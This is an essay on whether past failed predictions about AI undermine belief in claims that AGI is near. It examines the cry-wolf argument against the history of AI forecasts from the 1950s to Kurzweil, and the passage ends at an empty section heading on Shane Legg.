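# How past overpromising about AI affects belief in claims that AGI is near

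## The argument that AI has cried wolf too often

Since the 1950s, researchers and companies have repeatedly predicted that machines would soon match human intelligence, and the dates they gave have passed without it happening. Some leaders of today's AI companies now predict it within a few years. A common worry is that the earlier predictions have exhausted the public's trust, so that most people would dismiss even a correct claim that such a machine was close as salesmanship and carry on as before.

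Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do, but definitions vary. OpenAI's founding charter refers to "most economically valuable work", while other definitions require the ability to do every task, or independence in choosing goals. The choice of definition can move the expected date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

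Many definitions of AGI come from the companies that sell the most advanced models, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI, citing programming skill comparable to that of her company's best engineers. Others would call the same models very good programming tools. A similar disagreement arose in 2023, when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's model GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. So a forecaster who thinks AGI came on time and a critic who thinks it never came may agree on the facts and disagree only about the definition.

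An imminence claim is a statement that AGI will arrive within a few years. A danger warning is a statement that advanced AI could cause grave harm, with or without a date. The same people often make both, but an imminence claim is shown to be wrong if AGI doesn't arrive in time, while a warning without a date can't be overdue, and one with a probability attached is hard to refute quickly. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years at about 10%, an estimate that Jones (2026) attacks in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*. One year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence about whether that estimate is right.

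An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest in AI collapse after the technology disappoints expectations. The phrase came into wider use at a 1984 conference panel, whose transcript McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, described a worst case in which every start-up fails, the big companies lose interest, government money dries up, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He didn't think this was likely. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, added that exaggerated hopes came with exaggerated fears of losing jobs, privacy and control over one's life in general, so the mixture of hype and alarm is at least forty years old.

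### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who writes about the risks of advanced AI, connected these winters to how people would recognize AGI in a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He starts with an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when two actors in the room pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three students, no one reacted to or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

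Yudkowsky thinks that people check one another's faces before they react, and that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it settles for everyone at once whether to react. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but nobody is embarrassed to walk out when it rings.

Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no alarm of this kind, because every sign short of AGI itself will be open to dispute. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, one could conclude that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than people had supposed, and Yudkowsky mostly concluded the latter. The public can't rely on experts to see AGI coming either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics, in the last years before AGI, still objecting that no AI wrote computer science papers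 or held a truly sensible conversation. Both objections are less convincing now. Sarma and colleagues had language models draft most of their RAND study, under human direction, yet people still disagree about whether AGI is near. Yudkowsky's point is that they might disagree in the same way if AGI were thirty years away.

Yudkowsky mentions the AI winters only briefly. He writes that signs of AGI would have to be blatant to overcome the doubts of eminent researchers and "historical bad feelings about AI winters caused by hype". In his account, people hold back because they fear looking foolish, so a researcher who privately suspects that AGI is ten years off says nothing, having seen what happened to the last people who said so. The cry-wolf argument is instead about listeners who hear the claim and don't believe it. The two problems could reinforce each other, because if cautious people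 keep quiet, the public hears mostly from those with some other reason to speak.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the cry-wolf argument goes like this:

1. Confident forecasts of human-level AI have repeatedly failed.
2. People judge new claims by that record.
3. Today's claims come largely from people who profit from them.
4. So people discount the claims.
5. They would therefore discount a true one.

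This argument is a prediction about what audiences do, which is a separate question from what they should do. Someone who ignores a forecaster with a very poor record may be reasoning well and still be caught unprepared the one time the forecast is true.

Jones, writing for a British campaign called Pull the Plug, makes nearly the whole argument in a few angry paragraphs. Jones says the predictions failed, the alarm is self-promotion, journalists repeat it, and citizens grow suspicious and no longer know what to believe. But some of the failed predictions Jones lists weren't about AGI. Bill Gates promised in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, Elon Musk promised a man on Mars, and Mark Zuckerberg promised that everyone would work and shop in the metaverse. Jones also counts warnings about jobs and extinction as failures because the events haven't happened yet, which is fair only for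 warnings that came with a deadline.

The force of this argument depends largely on which past predictions listeners count. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, judges AI insiders by their own predictions, arguing that most have been wrong and that working in the industry makes insiders less reliable commentators. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, uses a much wider class of predictions. He compares current fears of AI to the interwar belief that chemical weapons would wipe out European civilisation and to Hans Morgenthau's judgement in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a third world war. If those predictions count, AI researchers lose credibility for the errors of people who knew nothing about machine learning, and could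 not regain it by improving their own forecasts.

The word "largely" is the weak point in the claim about profit. Company leaders do claim that AGI is near, and Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that even extinction warnings can advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Critics call this criti-hype, meaning criticism or alarm that accepts the makers' inflated claims and so advertises the product. But academic surveys and public forecasting sites also produce dates, and these have moved closer too. Jones's leading example of criti-hype is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic over fears that AI would wipe out humanity. His resignation is hard to explain as promotion for the company. Jones doesn't discuss this, and many readers may not distinguish such warnings from company promotion either.

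On the 1984 panel, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University made an early objection to the idea that disappointment leads to disbelief. In his experience, people who imagined that computers could do almost anything became quite cautious once he asked how a program might help in their own work. If they then got a system that was useful but less useful than they had hoped, he expected them to learn its limits and keep going. This was a poor forecast of what sponsors would do, since funding shrank later in the decade. It still seems right about customers, who can see what a disappointing program does and adjust. A person who hears that AGI is three years away has little to go on except the record of past predictions and who is speaking. Today's audiences use AI systems daily and can watch them improve, but they can't tell from this how far there is to go.

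The last premise doesn't follow from the others alone. People would discount a true claim along with the false ones only if they couldn't tell them apart. Yudkowsky's thesis that the signs will always be arguable supplies that condition, but anyone who thinks a test or demonstration could settle the matter should reject the conclusion, even if they accept everything before it. Discounting is also a matter of degree. A listener who gives company forecasts a quarter of the weight the companies want has discounted them, but might still think a one-in-ten chance of something enormous is worth preparing for.

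### Three ways of learning not to believe

People who say that AI has cried wolf tend to run together three mental processes, which have different causes and make different predictions.

In the cry-wolf effect proper, earlier false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. The more false alarms people have lived through, the less they should react to the next, and somebody too young to remember any should react in full. The effect doesn't require people to suspect bad motives, since a resident can learn to ignore a siren without holding any opinion about whoever operates it. A run of accurate warnings ought to restore the response. Of the three processes, only this one requires the past alarms to have been false, so it should be weaker if they were early, vague or partly right.

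The psychologist William McGuire proposed the idea of inoculation, comparing beliefs to bodies raised in a germ-free environment. People who have never heard an objection to what they believe have no defences ready. If they first hear a weak version of the objection together with its refutation, they should resist a strong version later.

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on 168 students at the University of Illinois, using health beliefs that hardly anyone questioned, such as that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year. The students, who thought they were taking a test of analytic thinking, read short messages attacking or defending a belief and then marked their agreement on a 15-point scale. Agreement averaged 12.44 for beliefs that McGuire left alone and 9.94 for beliefs attacked without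 any defence. When students had first read a refutation of the same arguments used in the attack, agreement averaged 12.16. When the attack used arguments that the refutation hadn't covered, agreement averaged 9.96, so the refutation gave practically no protection. Adding positive reasons for the belief to the refutation raised agreement after these new arguments to 11.25. In two earlier studies, where days passed between defence and attack, refutation alone did protect against new arguments. McGuire guessed that people need time to find support for a belief they have never had to defend.

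For AI, the protected belief would be that AGI is far away. Someone who has read a good debunking of a bad argument for imminent AGI would probably resist a better version of that argument later, even if no forecast had failed. The protected belief needn't be true, as with the belief that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray, which doctors have long since abandoned. The resistance should be fairly specific, at least at first, so a new kind of evidence should persuade people when a stronger statement of the old argument doesn't.

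These results may not apply well to beliefs about AGI. McGuire warned that they might not hold for controversial beliefs, because people who hold such beliefs already know that others attack them and have more reason to collect support. The idea that AGI is remote may have been a truism in 2005, but it plainly isn't one now.

Persuasion knowledge is what people know about how others try to persuade them. Friestad and Wright (1994) brought the idea into consumer research in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe it as consumers' grasp of common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to gain by them. A shopper who recognises "only two left in stock" as a tactic no longer treats it as information about stock. A listener who decides that "AGI by 2028" is a pitch to investors may likewise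 stop treating it as information about when AGI will arrive, even on first hearing it and even if the company has never made a forecast before.

Of the three processes, only this one depends on who is speaking. The same claim should lose more credibility coming from a chief executive who is raising money than from a retired professor. The process does not always lead to disbelief. Isaac and Grayson (2017), in *Beyond Skepticism*, found that when a persuader uses a tactic people find credible, thinking about persuasion makes them judge the persuader and the product more favourably.

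A resignation like Coxon's helps to distinguish the three explanations. If false alarms have worn people out, they should dismiss a departing researcher as readily as anyone else. If they are resisting a sales pitch, they should listen more closely to someone who has given up the job. If they have been inoculated, their response should depend on whether the researcher brings an argument they haven't already seen refuted. The explanations also suggest different remedies. If the public is tired of false alarms, a company that correctly claims AGI is near would do best to have forecast accurately for some years beforehand. If the public is wary of sales pitches, the company might do better to let someone else make the announcement.

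## What AI researchers promised from the 1950s to the 1980s

The first premise of the cry-wolf argument is that confident forecasts of human-level AI have repeatedly failed. It relies heavily on a 1957 lecture to operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve how factories and organisations run. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave the lecture and wrote it with Allen Newell, his partner on some of the first AI programs. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) includes long extracts.

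Simon began by saying that his audience's methods worked only on well-structured problems, which a person can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of an executive's decisions are not like that. Drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, means choosing words rather than calculating numbers. Simon said that computers had begun to solve these messier problems too, by using heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. He then predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that within the same period most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs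 are like.

The chess prediction is the easiest to check. It came true thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Whether the predictions about music and psychology came true depends on who is judging. Simon told the meeting that a competent judge already found music composed by a computer at the University of Illinois aesthetically interesting, so he may have thought the music prediction was already halfway to coming true.

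None of the four predictions is a forecast of AGI. The sentence closest to one says that machines will handle the whole range of problems to which people have applied their minds, but its only date is "in a visible future". Simon also warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

The lecture's tone bothered at least one reader straight away. *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, a reply in the journal that printed the lecture, offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess forecast. Their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), includes Simon's verdict that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that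 he would make them again in the same position. That view is defensible if direction is what matters, but a listener in 1957 who was deciding what to prepare for needed the date, and chess took forty years instead of ten.

### Dates for human-level machines

Other researchers did put dates on something like AGI. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traced many of the famous quotations to their original sources. It was part of an inquiry into AI risk by the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder.

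The most explicit dates came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. This assumed it would be done within a century at all, which he thought more likely than not. He explained his reasoning in 1962. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and only about a million of those years involved human forms, so the hard part should be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from the lizard to a baby would cost many times more, and going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton only a little more. He guessed that all this would be done in 1978 and cost around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

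Over eleven years, Good's central date slipped by fifteen years. He gave a range each time, as a careful forecaster should, but even the latest date in his last range, 2004, passed without such a machine being built. He was also forecasting more than AGI, since his "ultraintelligent machine" would far surpass any person in every intellectual activity and would design better machines than itself.

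Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was vaguer. In 1961 he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within our lifetime. He was 33 and lived until 2016. In 1967 he dropped the "may" and wrote that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he was predicting this for the 1990s. The 1967 prediction is one of the best single pieces of evidence for the first premise because it is confident, published and about general ability.

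In his most quoted line, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this was a forecast of human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. Simon listed driving earth-moving equipment, other work in rough surroundings, and services that depend on meeting people face to face.

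The context helps Simon less than this suggests. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that each party benefits from doing what it is relatively best at, even when one party is better at everything. If machines could do any work but there weren't enough of them, people would still have jobs. Simon himself separated the two claims, saying first what machines could do "technologically" and then what would happen "economically". The full passage therefore shows that he didn't promise mass unemployment by 1980, but it doesn't change his technical claim, which was plainly false in 1980.

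The most startling quotation of the period, attributed to Minsky, is probably not genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky vehemently denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and still called the quotation "made up" in the 1990s. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach never saw a demonstration and that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

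The denial isn't conclusive. Muehlhauser knew of no surviving copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later said he had shared the "realism" of John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent system in four to four hundred years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981. Still, the 1967 sentence is better evidence that Minsky overpromised, because he published it himself.

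*Life*'s readers saw an eminent scientist promise a humanlike machine by 1978, while colleagues of his thought fifteen years was more realistic. Probably few of those readers heard that he disowned the promise. A forecast that nobody made can damage a field's credibility as much as a real one, but it is no reason to think worse of the scientists it was attributed to.

### The people who weren't persuaded

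The famous early forecasts came from researchers who chose to make them, while most early AI papers don't predict when human-level machines would arrive. Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The earliest survey he found dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years.

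Those deadlines fell in 1992 and 2022. Just over a quarter of the respondents made forecasts that had clearly failed by the first deadline, while the largest group chose a date after the second. The survey didn't ask how sure people were. It came after fifteen years of hard experience, so it may understate how hopeful the same people were in 1960.

Some eminent outsiders were unconvinced even then. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, described what AI programs couldn't do. McCarthy told him his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static. Pierce said he was not at all converted. When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could one day read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon,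 the founder of information theory, had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave AI its name. He wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

Muehlhauser tried to estimate what he would have believed at the time. After less than 15 hours of study, spent mostly talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their optimism. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He concedes that hindsight makes this hard to judge, but his estimate suggests that evidence against the forecasts was available at the time.

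Much of that evidence was in one report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), which checked Simon's ten-year predictions two years before they were due. Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher whose brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, the research institute that had backed some of Newell and Simon's work. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert through this connection to evaluate its AI research, and Newell and Simon vigorously attacked the report.

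The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby announced that a geometry program had found a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus checked and found that Pappus had given the same proof around AD 300. It showed that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, a theorem that schoolchildren learn.

The claims about chess were worse. In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw wrote that their chess program was not yet fully debugged but was good in the opening. A year later the mathematician Norbert Wiener told philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly up to some point in the middle game. The Newell, Shaw and Simon program lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus blamed its makers for staying silent while exaggerated accounts of it spread.

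Hubert Dreyfus found the same pattern in field after field: early, dramatic success on easy cases, then a confident prediction, then a stall. Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program that proved geometry theorems, wrote in 1960 that hardly an expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. In 1957 Edwin Reifler expected a device that could read a whole printed page at a glance in about two years. In 1959 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel reported that the best estimates for a reliable print reader were now about five years. In 1963 the Harvard linguist Anthony Oettinger still saw nothing coming that could handle more than very uniform type. Dreyfus compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. He said he judged the failures only against the expectations of people in the field.

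Dreyfus argued that the programs stalled because digital computers lacked three human abilities. People use their awareness of a whole situation to guide their attention, as when a chess player notices an undefended rook without checking the pieces one by one. They can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, and they tolerate ambiguity until the context settles it. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and declared one of them, which included translating and using everyday language, "totally intractable" for digital computers. He predicted that progress there would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort.

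Digital computers now converse in everyday language, so Dreyfus's claim, read literally, is also a failed forecast. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus sometimes wrote "digital computer" when he meant one running the programs of his day, and judges the critique largely correct and impressive in hindsight. Dreyfus also quoted with approval Shannon's suggestion that the right machine might be one whose individual components had no simple, describable function. This fairly describes a modern neural network, though it runs on ordinary digital chips. Dreyfus was right about the decade and its methods, but wrong, or at best careless, about what digital hardware could ever do.

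The researchers Dreyfus criticized thought he was unfair. The mathematician Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Its chapter "Liars?" discusses whether Simon had hidden difficulties or implied that the chess prediction had almost come true.

### Translation, Lighthill and the first cuts

Researchers first lost funding over their promises about machine translation. The early programs were mechanical dictionaries that translated word by word. They were built quickly and worked well enough to excite people. Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had solved many problems in a short time and mistook this for a sign that a working system was near, but these were the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. A dictionary can't choose between two possible translations of a word or tell which of two grammatical readings the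 writer intended.

By the mid-1960s five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation. In 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Sponsors withdrew their support as a direct result of the broken promise, but the promise was of a translating machine, and they could see that its output was bad.

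A British review came closer to judging AI as a whole. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view, and he spent two months reading and talking to people in the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two that consisted mainly of building robots. Lighthill found respectable but disappointing achievements in the first two areas and the weakest results in the bridge, which he thought was the only thing that made AI a single field.

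Lighthill's main technical explanation for AI's disappointing results was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. If each chess position allows thirty moves, a program that looks two moves ahead must consider 900 positions, and one that looks four ahead must consider 810,000. Methods that worked on a table top of coloured blocks failed on larger problems, and faster computers hardly helped. Lighthill noticed that programs succeeded when their makers had built in a great deal of detailed human knowledge about one narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. He took this reliance on human knowledge as a setback for the grander versions of AI.

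In the report, Lighthill, who was advising a funder, also reasons the way the cry-wolf argument says people do. Able and respected scientists had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He answered that it would be wise to compare past predictions with performance. That record was not his only reason for doubt, since he had also looked at what current programs could do. He was right to doubt those forecasts but wrong in some of his other doubts. For example, he wrote that getting machines to recognise handwriting appeared "completely out of reach".

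John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, objected that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited many authors but no specific papers. The British government still ended its support for AI research in all but two universities, and the academic establishment's loss of confidence lasted almost a decade.

In the United States, the causes were more mixed. Funding from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, fell at about the same time, but Congress had also passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the agency to fund military missions ahead of basic research. That would have reduced AI funding whatever researchers had promised. Historians also disagree about how severe this first AI winter was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

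### How an expert system worked

The boom came from expert systems, which deliberately did what Lighthill had counted as a setback. They applied hand-written rules taken from human specialists to one narrow job. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used the best-known commercial one, R1. Digital let customers choose their own parts, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check each order for missing parts and work out how its 90 or so components would fit together. Digital had tried to automate this with ordinary programs and failed.

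In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott describes building the program R1 at Carnegie Mellon University, starting in December 1978. Each of its rules has the form "if these things are true, then do this". In simplified form, one rule is that if the program is fitting circuit modules into a cabinet, the next module connects terminals and has not yet been given panel space, and enough slots of the right type are free, then the program checks whether the panel has space for that module.

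R1 keeps a description of the order and of the half-finished design in a working memory. On each cycle it compares every rule with that memory and finds those whose conditions all hold. If there are several, it generally picks the most specific, on the assumption that somebody wrote that rule for such a case. Carrying out the rule's action changes the memory, so different rules apply on the next cycle. A part of the job is done when no more of its rules apply. A typical order takes about a thousand of these steps, and R1 never has to go back and undo one.

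McDermott gave R1 an order, showed the result to Digital's specialists, and wrote new rules to fix the mistakes they found. The first prototype had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it already had half the knowledge it needed, but it had only a third, because the special cases took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. By September 1979 R1 had 750 rules.

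His promises for the program were modest and easy to check. He said R1 would configure at least 75% of orders correctly by the end of September 1979 and would be easy to correct when it made mistakes. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare. Six of Digital's experts then checked its work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes. All were easy to fix, and all but two were at a finer level of detail than human configurers worked to. Digital began using R1 regularly in January 1980.

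Accounts differ on how much money the R1/XCon program saved or earned. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, puts the saving at about $40 million a year by 1986. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives $25 million a year, and reports that the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) describes the $40 million as extra revenue over nearly four years.

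### Boom and collapse

According to Russell and Norvig, by 1988 Digital had 40 expert systems in use, the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 more in development, and nearly every large American corporation had its own AI group. They write that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Toosi and colleagues say Japan spent more than $1.3 billion on it. Partly in response, American companies formed a research consortium and DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme, whose aims included self-driving vehicles. Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

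Muehlhauser thinks this second wave of hype was mostly about useful, narrow products, though he calls the evidence mixed. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but the rest was about the difficulty of getting even simple programs to work. Two years later the same writer reported that expert systems were likely to do better than human experts only in uses that were "very specialized and very few". Muehlhauser also used a collection of published forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, which contained only three from between 1971 and 1992. Those three were based on estimates of how soon computers would match the brain's processing power and had little to do with expert systems.

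The industry promised expert systems that each did one job, but at least one customer expected something much closer to AGI. On the 1984 panel where Drew McDermott described an AI winter, Roger Schank of Yale recalled a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer believed that an expert system held everything a person knew and so behaved just like that person. When Schank replied that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer answered that this was what expert systems were.

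Schank had overpromised too. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years. He told the panel that the ten years were up and he hadn't done it. He was more worried about big companies than about the public, which he thought would always overestimate what computers could do. Many companies had set up AI groups whose members had learned the subject from a book. When those groups failed to deliver, he expected company presidents to complain directly to the Secretary of Defense.

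An audience member asked for successful systems other than R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history". Panelist John McDermott named several but admitted that he didn't know how much money most of them saved. Ron Ohlander, speaking for DARPA, expected some failures and a shakeout among companies but thought government funding was likely to continue and perhaps grow.

In 1984 Drew McDermott described a worst case for AI in 1989. He meant it as a warning and didn't expect it to come true, but a good part of it did. The online reference article *AI winter* dates the collapse of the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run AI's main programming language, to 1987. In 1988 the Strategic Computing programme cancelled new spending on AI. The Fifth Generation project quietly dropped its original goals in the 1990s, and expert systems slowly declined to their low point around 1993.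 Toosi and colleagues write that researchers came to avoid the name "AI" and called their work "informatics" or "analytics", much as McDermott had imagined.

He was wrong that the disaster was complete, because some of the start-ups survived by changing what they sold. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* describes how vendors such as Intellicorp and Inference Corporation moved from Lisp machines to personal computers, which helps explain why demand for Lisp machines fell. One expert system went on to design 93% of the logic gates in the processor of a large Digital computer.

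Expert systems disappointed people partly because R1's success didn't generalise. John McDermott admitted that its task had been "a perfect size". He thought Digital would probably never have adopted R1 if he had started with the company's other main line of computers, which had more than ten times as many components and looser rules for combining them. According to Middlesex University, R1 later needed expensive rewriting to keep it running.

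Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, criticised the design of such programs, which usually ran on canned tactics instead of first principles and often had no record of where their knowledge stopped. Without that record, a program can't recognise which cases to refer to someone else, as a doctor can. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University told the 1984 panel that the hardest part was analysing what an expert knows. He said that some people could build excellent systems and others couldn't, even with the same tools, and predicted that AI would be blamed for the second group's failures.

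### How much of the first premise survives

Before 1973, several of the field's leaders, including Simon, Minsky and Good, predicted when machines would reach human level or be able to do any human job. Every prediction with a date before 2000 was wrong, as were the forecasts of more than a quarter of the researchers surveyed in 1972. The case against these predictions doesn't depend on the *Life* article.

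The early forecasts of AGI came from a fairly small group of people over about fifteen years. The broken promises of the 1980s were about how widely narrow software could be used and how profitable it would be, so the second AI winter was not a second false alarm about AGI. When a company oversold expert systems in 1985, it showed that people with something to sell exaggerate, which bears on the persuasion-knowledge explanation of disbelief. But its exaggeration is very weak evidence about whether researchers can tell when AGI is close, because the company never claimed to know.

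The failures seem to have had a more lasting effect on forecasters than on sponsors. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and when funding returned in the 1980s some older researchers warned younger ones against overclaiming. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* in 1982 that the struggle for funds had once locked the field into "ever-increasing exaggeration", and he feared it would happen again. The British government, by contrast, nearly stopped funding AI in 1973 but resumed within about ten years. No one had built the promised human-level machines by then, though Digital had a program that could configure computers.

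## AGI dates given since 1990, and what became of them

After the failures of the 1960s, few experts would put a date on human-level AI. Those who began to do so again in the 1990s mostly relied on the falling price of computing, a trend anyone could check. They chose dates decades away, most of which are still in the future.

### Dates based on cheaper computers

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician who also wrote science fiction, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of understanding the world would stop working after it. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific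 dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also expected that if no Singularity was coming, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers wouldn't be able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Hardware progress did not level off then.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec used the same trend to estimate a date. He started with the retina, which detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second. As a check, Moravec noted that Deep Blue had roughly matched Kasparov with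 a thirtieth of that power, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured how much Kasparov used.

Moravec predicted that $1,000 machines with a brain's worth of computing power would appear in the 2020s. Grace (2015) found that prices were close to his trend line. If they kept falling tenfold every four years, as she estimated, $1,000 would have bought that much computing by about 2023. His hardware forecast has therefore held up well, but hardware was not enough. Grace calculated that by 2015 a brain's worth of computing would cost about $3 an hour to run, so if software hardly mattered, robots would have been replacing people by then. Moravec had become less optimistic by 2009, when he wrote that closing the gap between robots and people would take another 20 or 30 years, and that robots would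 be more intelligent than people "well before 2050".

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has kept the same date the longest. According to TWiT, a podcast network, he first predicted in 1999 that AGI would arrive by 2029, and a year later a conference of experts at Stanford put it a hundred years away. According to Fortune (2026), his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* repeated the 2029 date and predicted that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045. In 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, concluded from an interview that Kurzweil had moved his date to about 2032. Kurzweil emailed to say he had "not revised and not redefined" the forecast, and Marcus (2024) published the correction. Kurzweil said that by AGI he meant AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can, and that matching the best human poets might take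 longer.

His definition of AGI has changed more than his date. On the TWiT podcast he described AGI as matching experts in every field at the same time. No educated person can do that, so a system could meet his other definition in 2029 and fall far short of this one.

Kurzweil defends his forecast by citing his record. By his count, 86% of the 147 predictions he made in the late 1990s for 2009 were correct. When Fortune (2017) asked for one that hadn't come true, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

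### Shane Legg's probabilities

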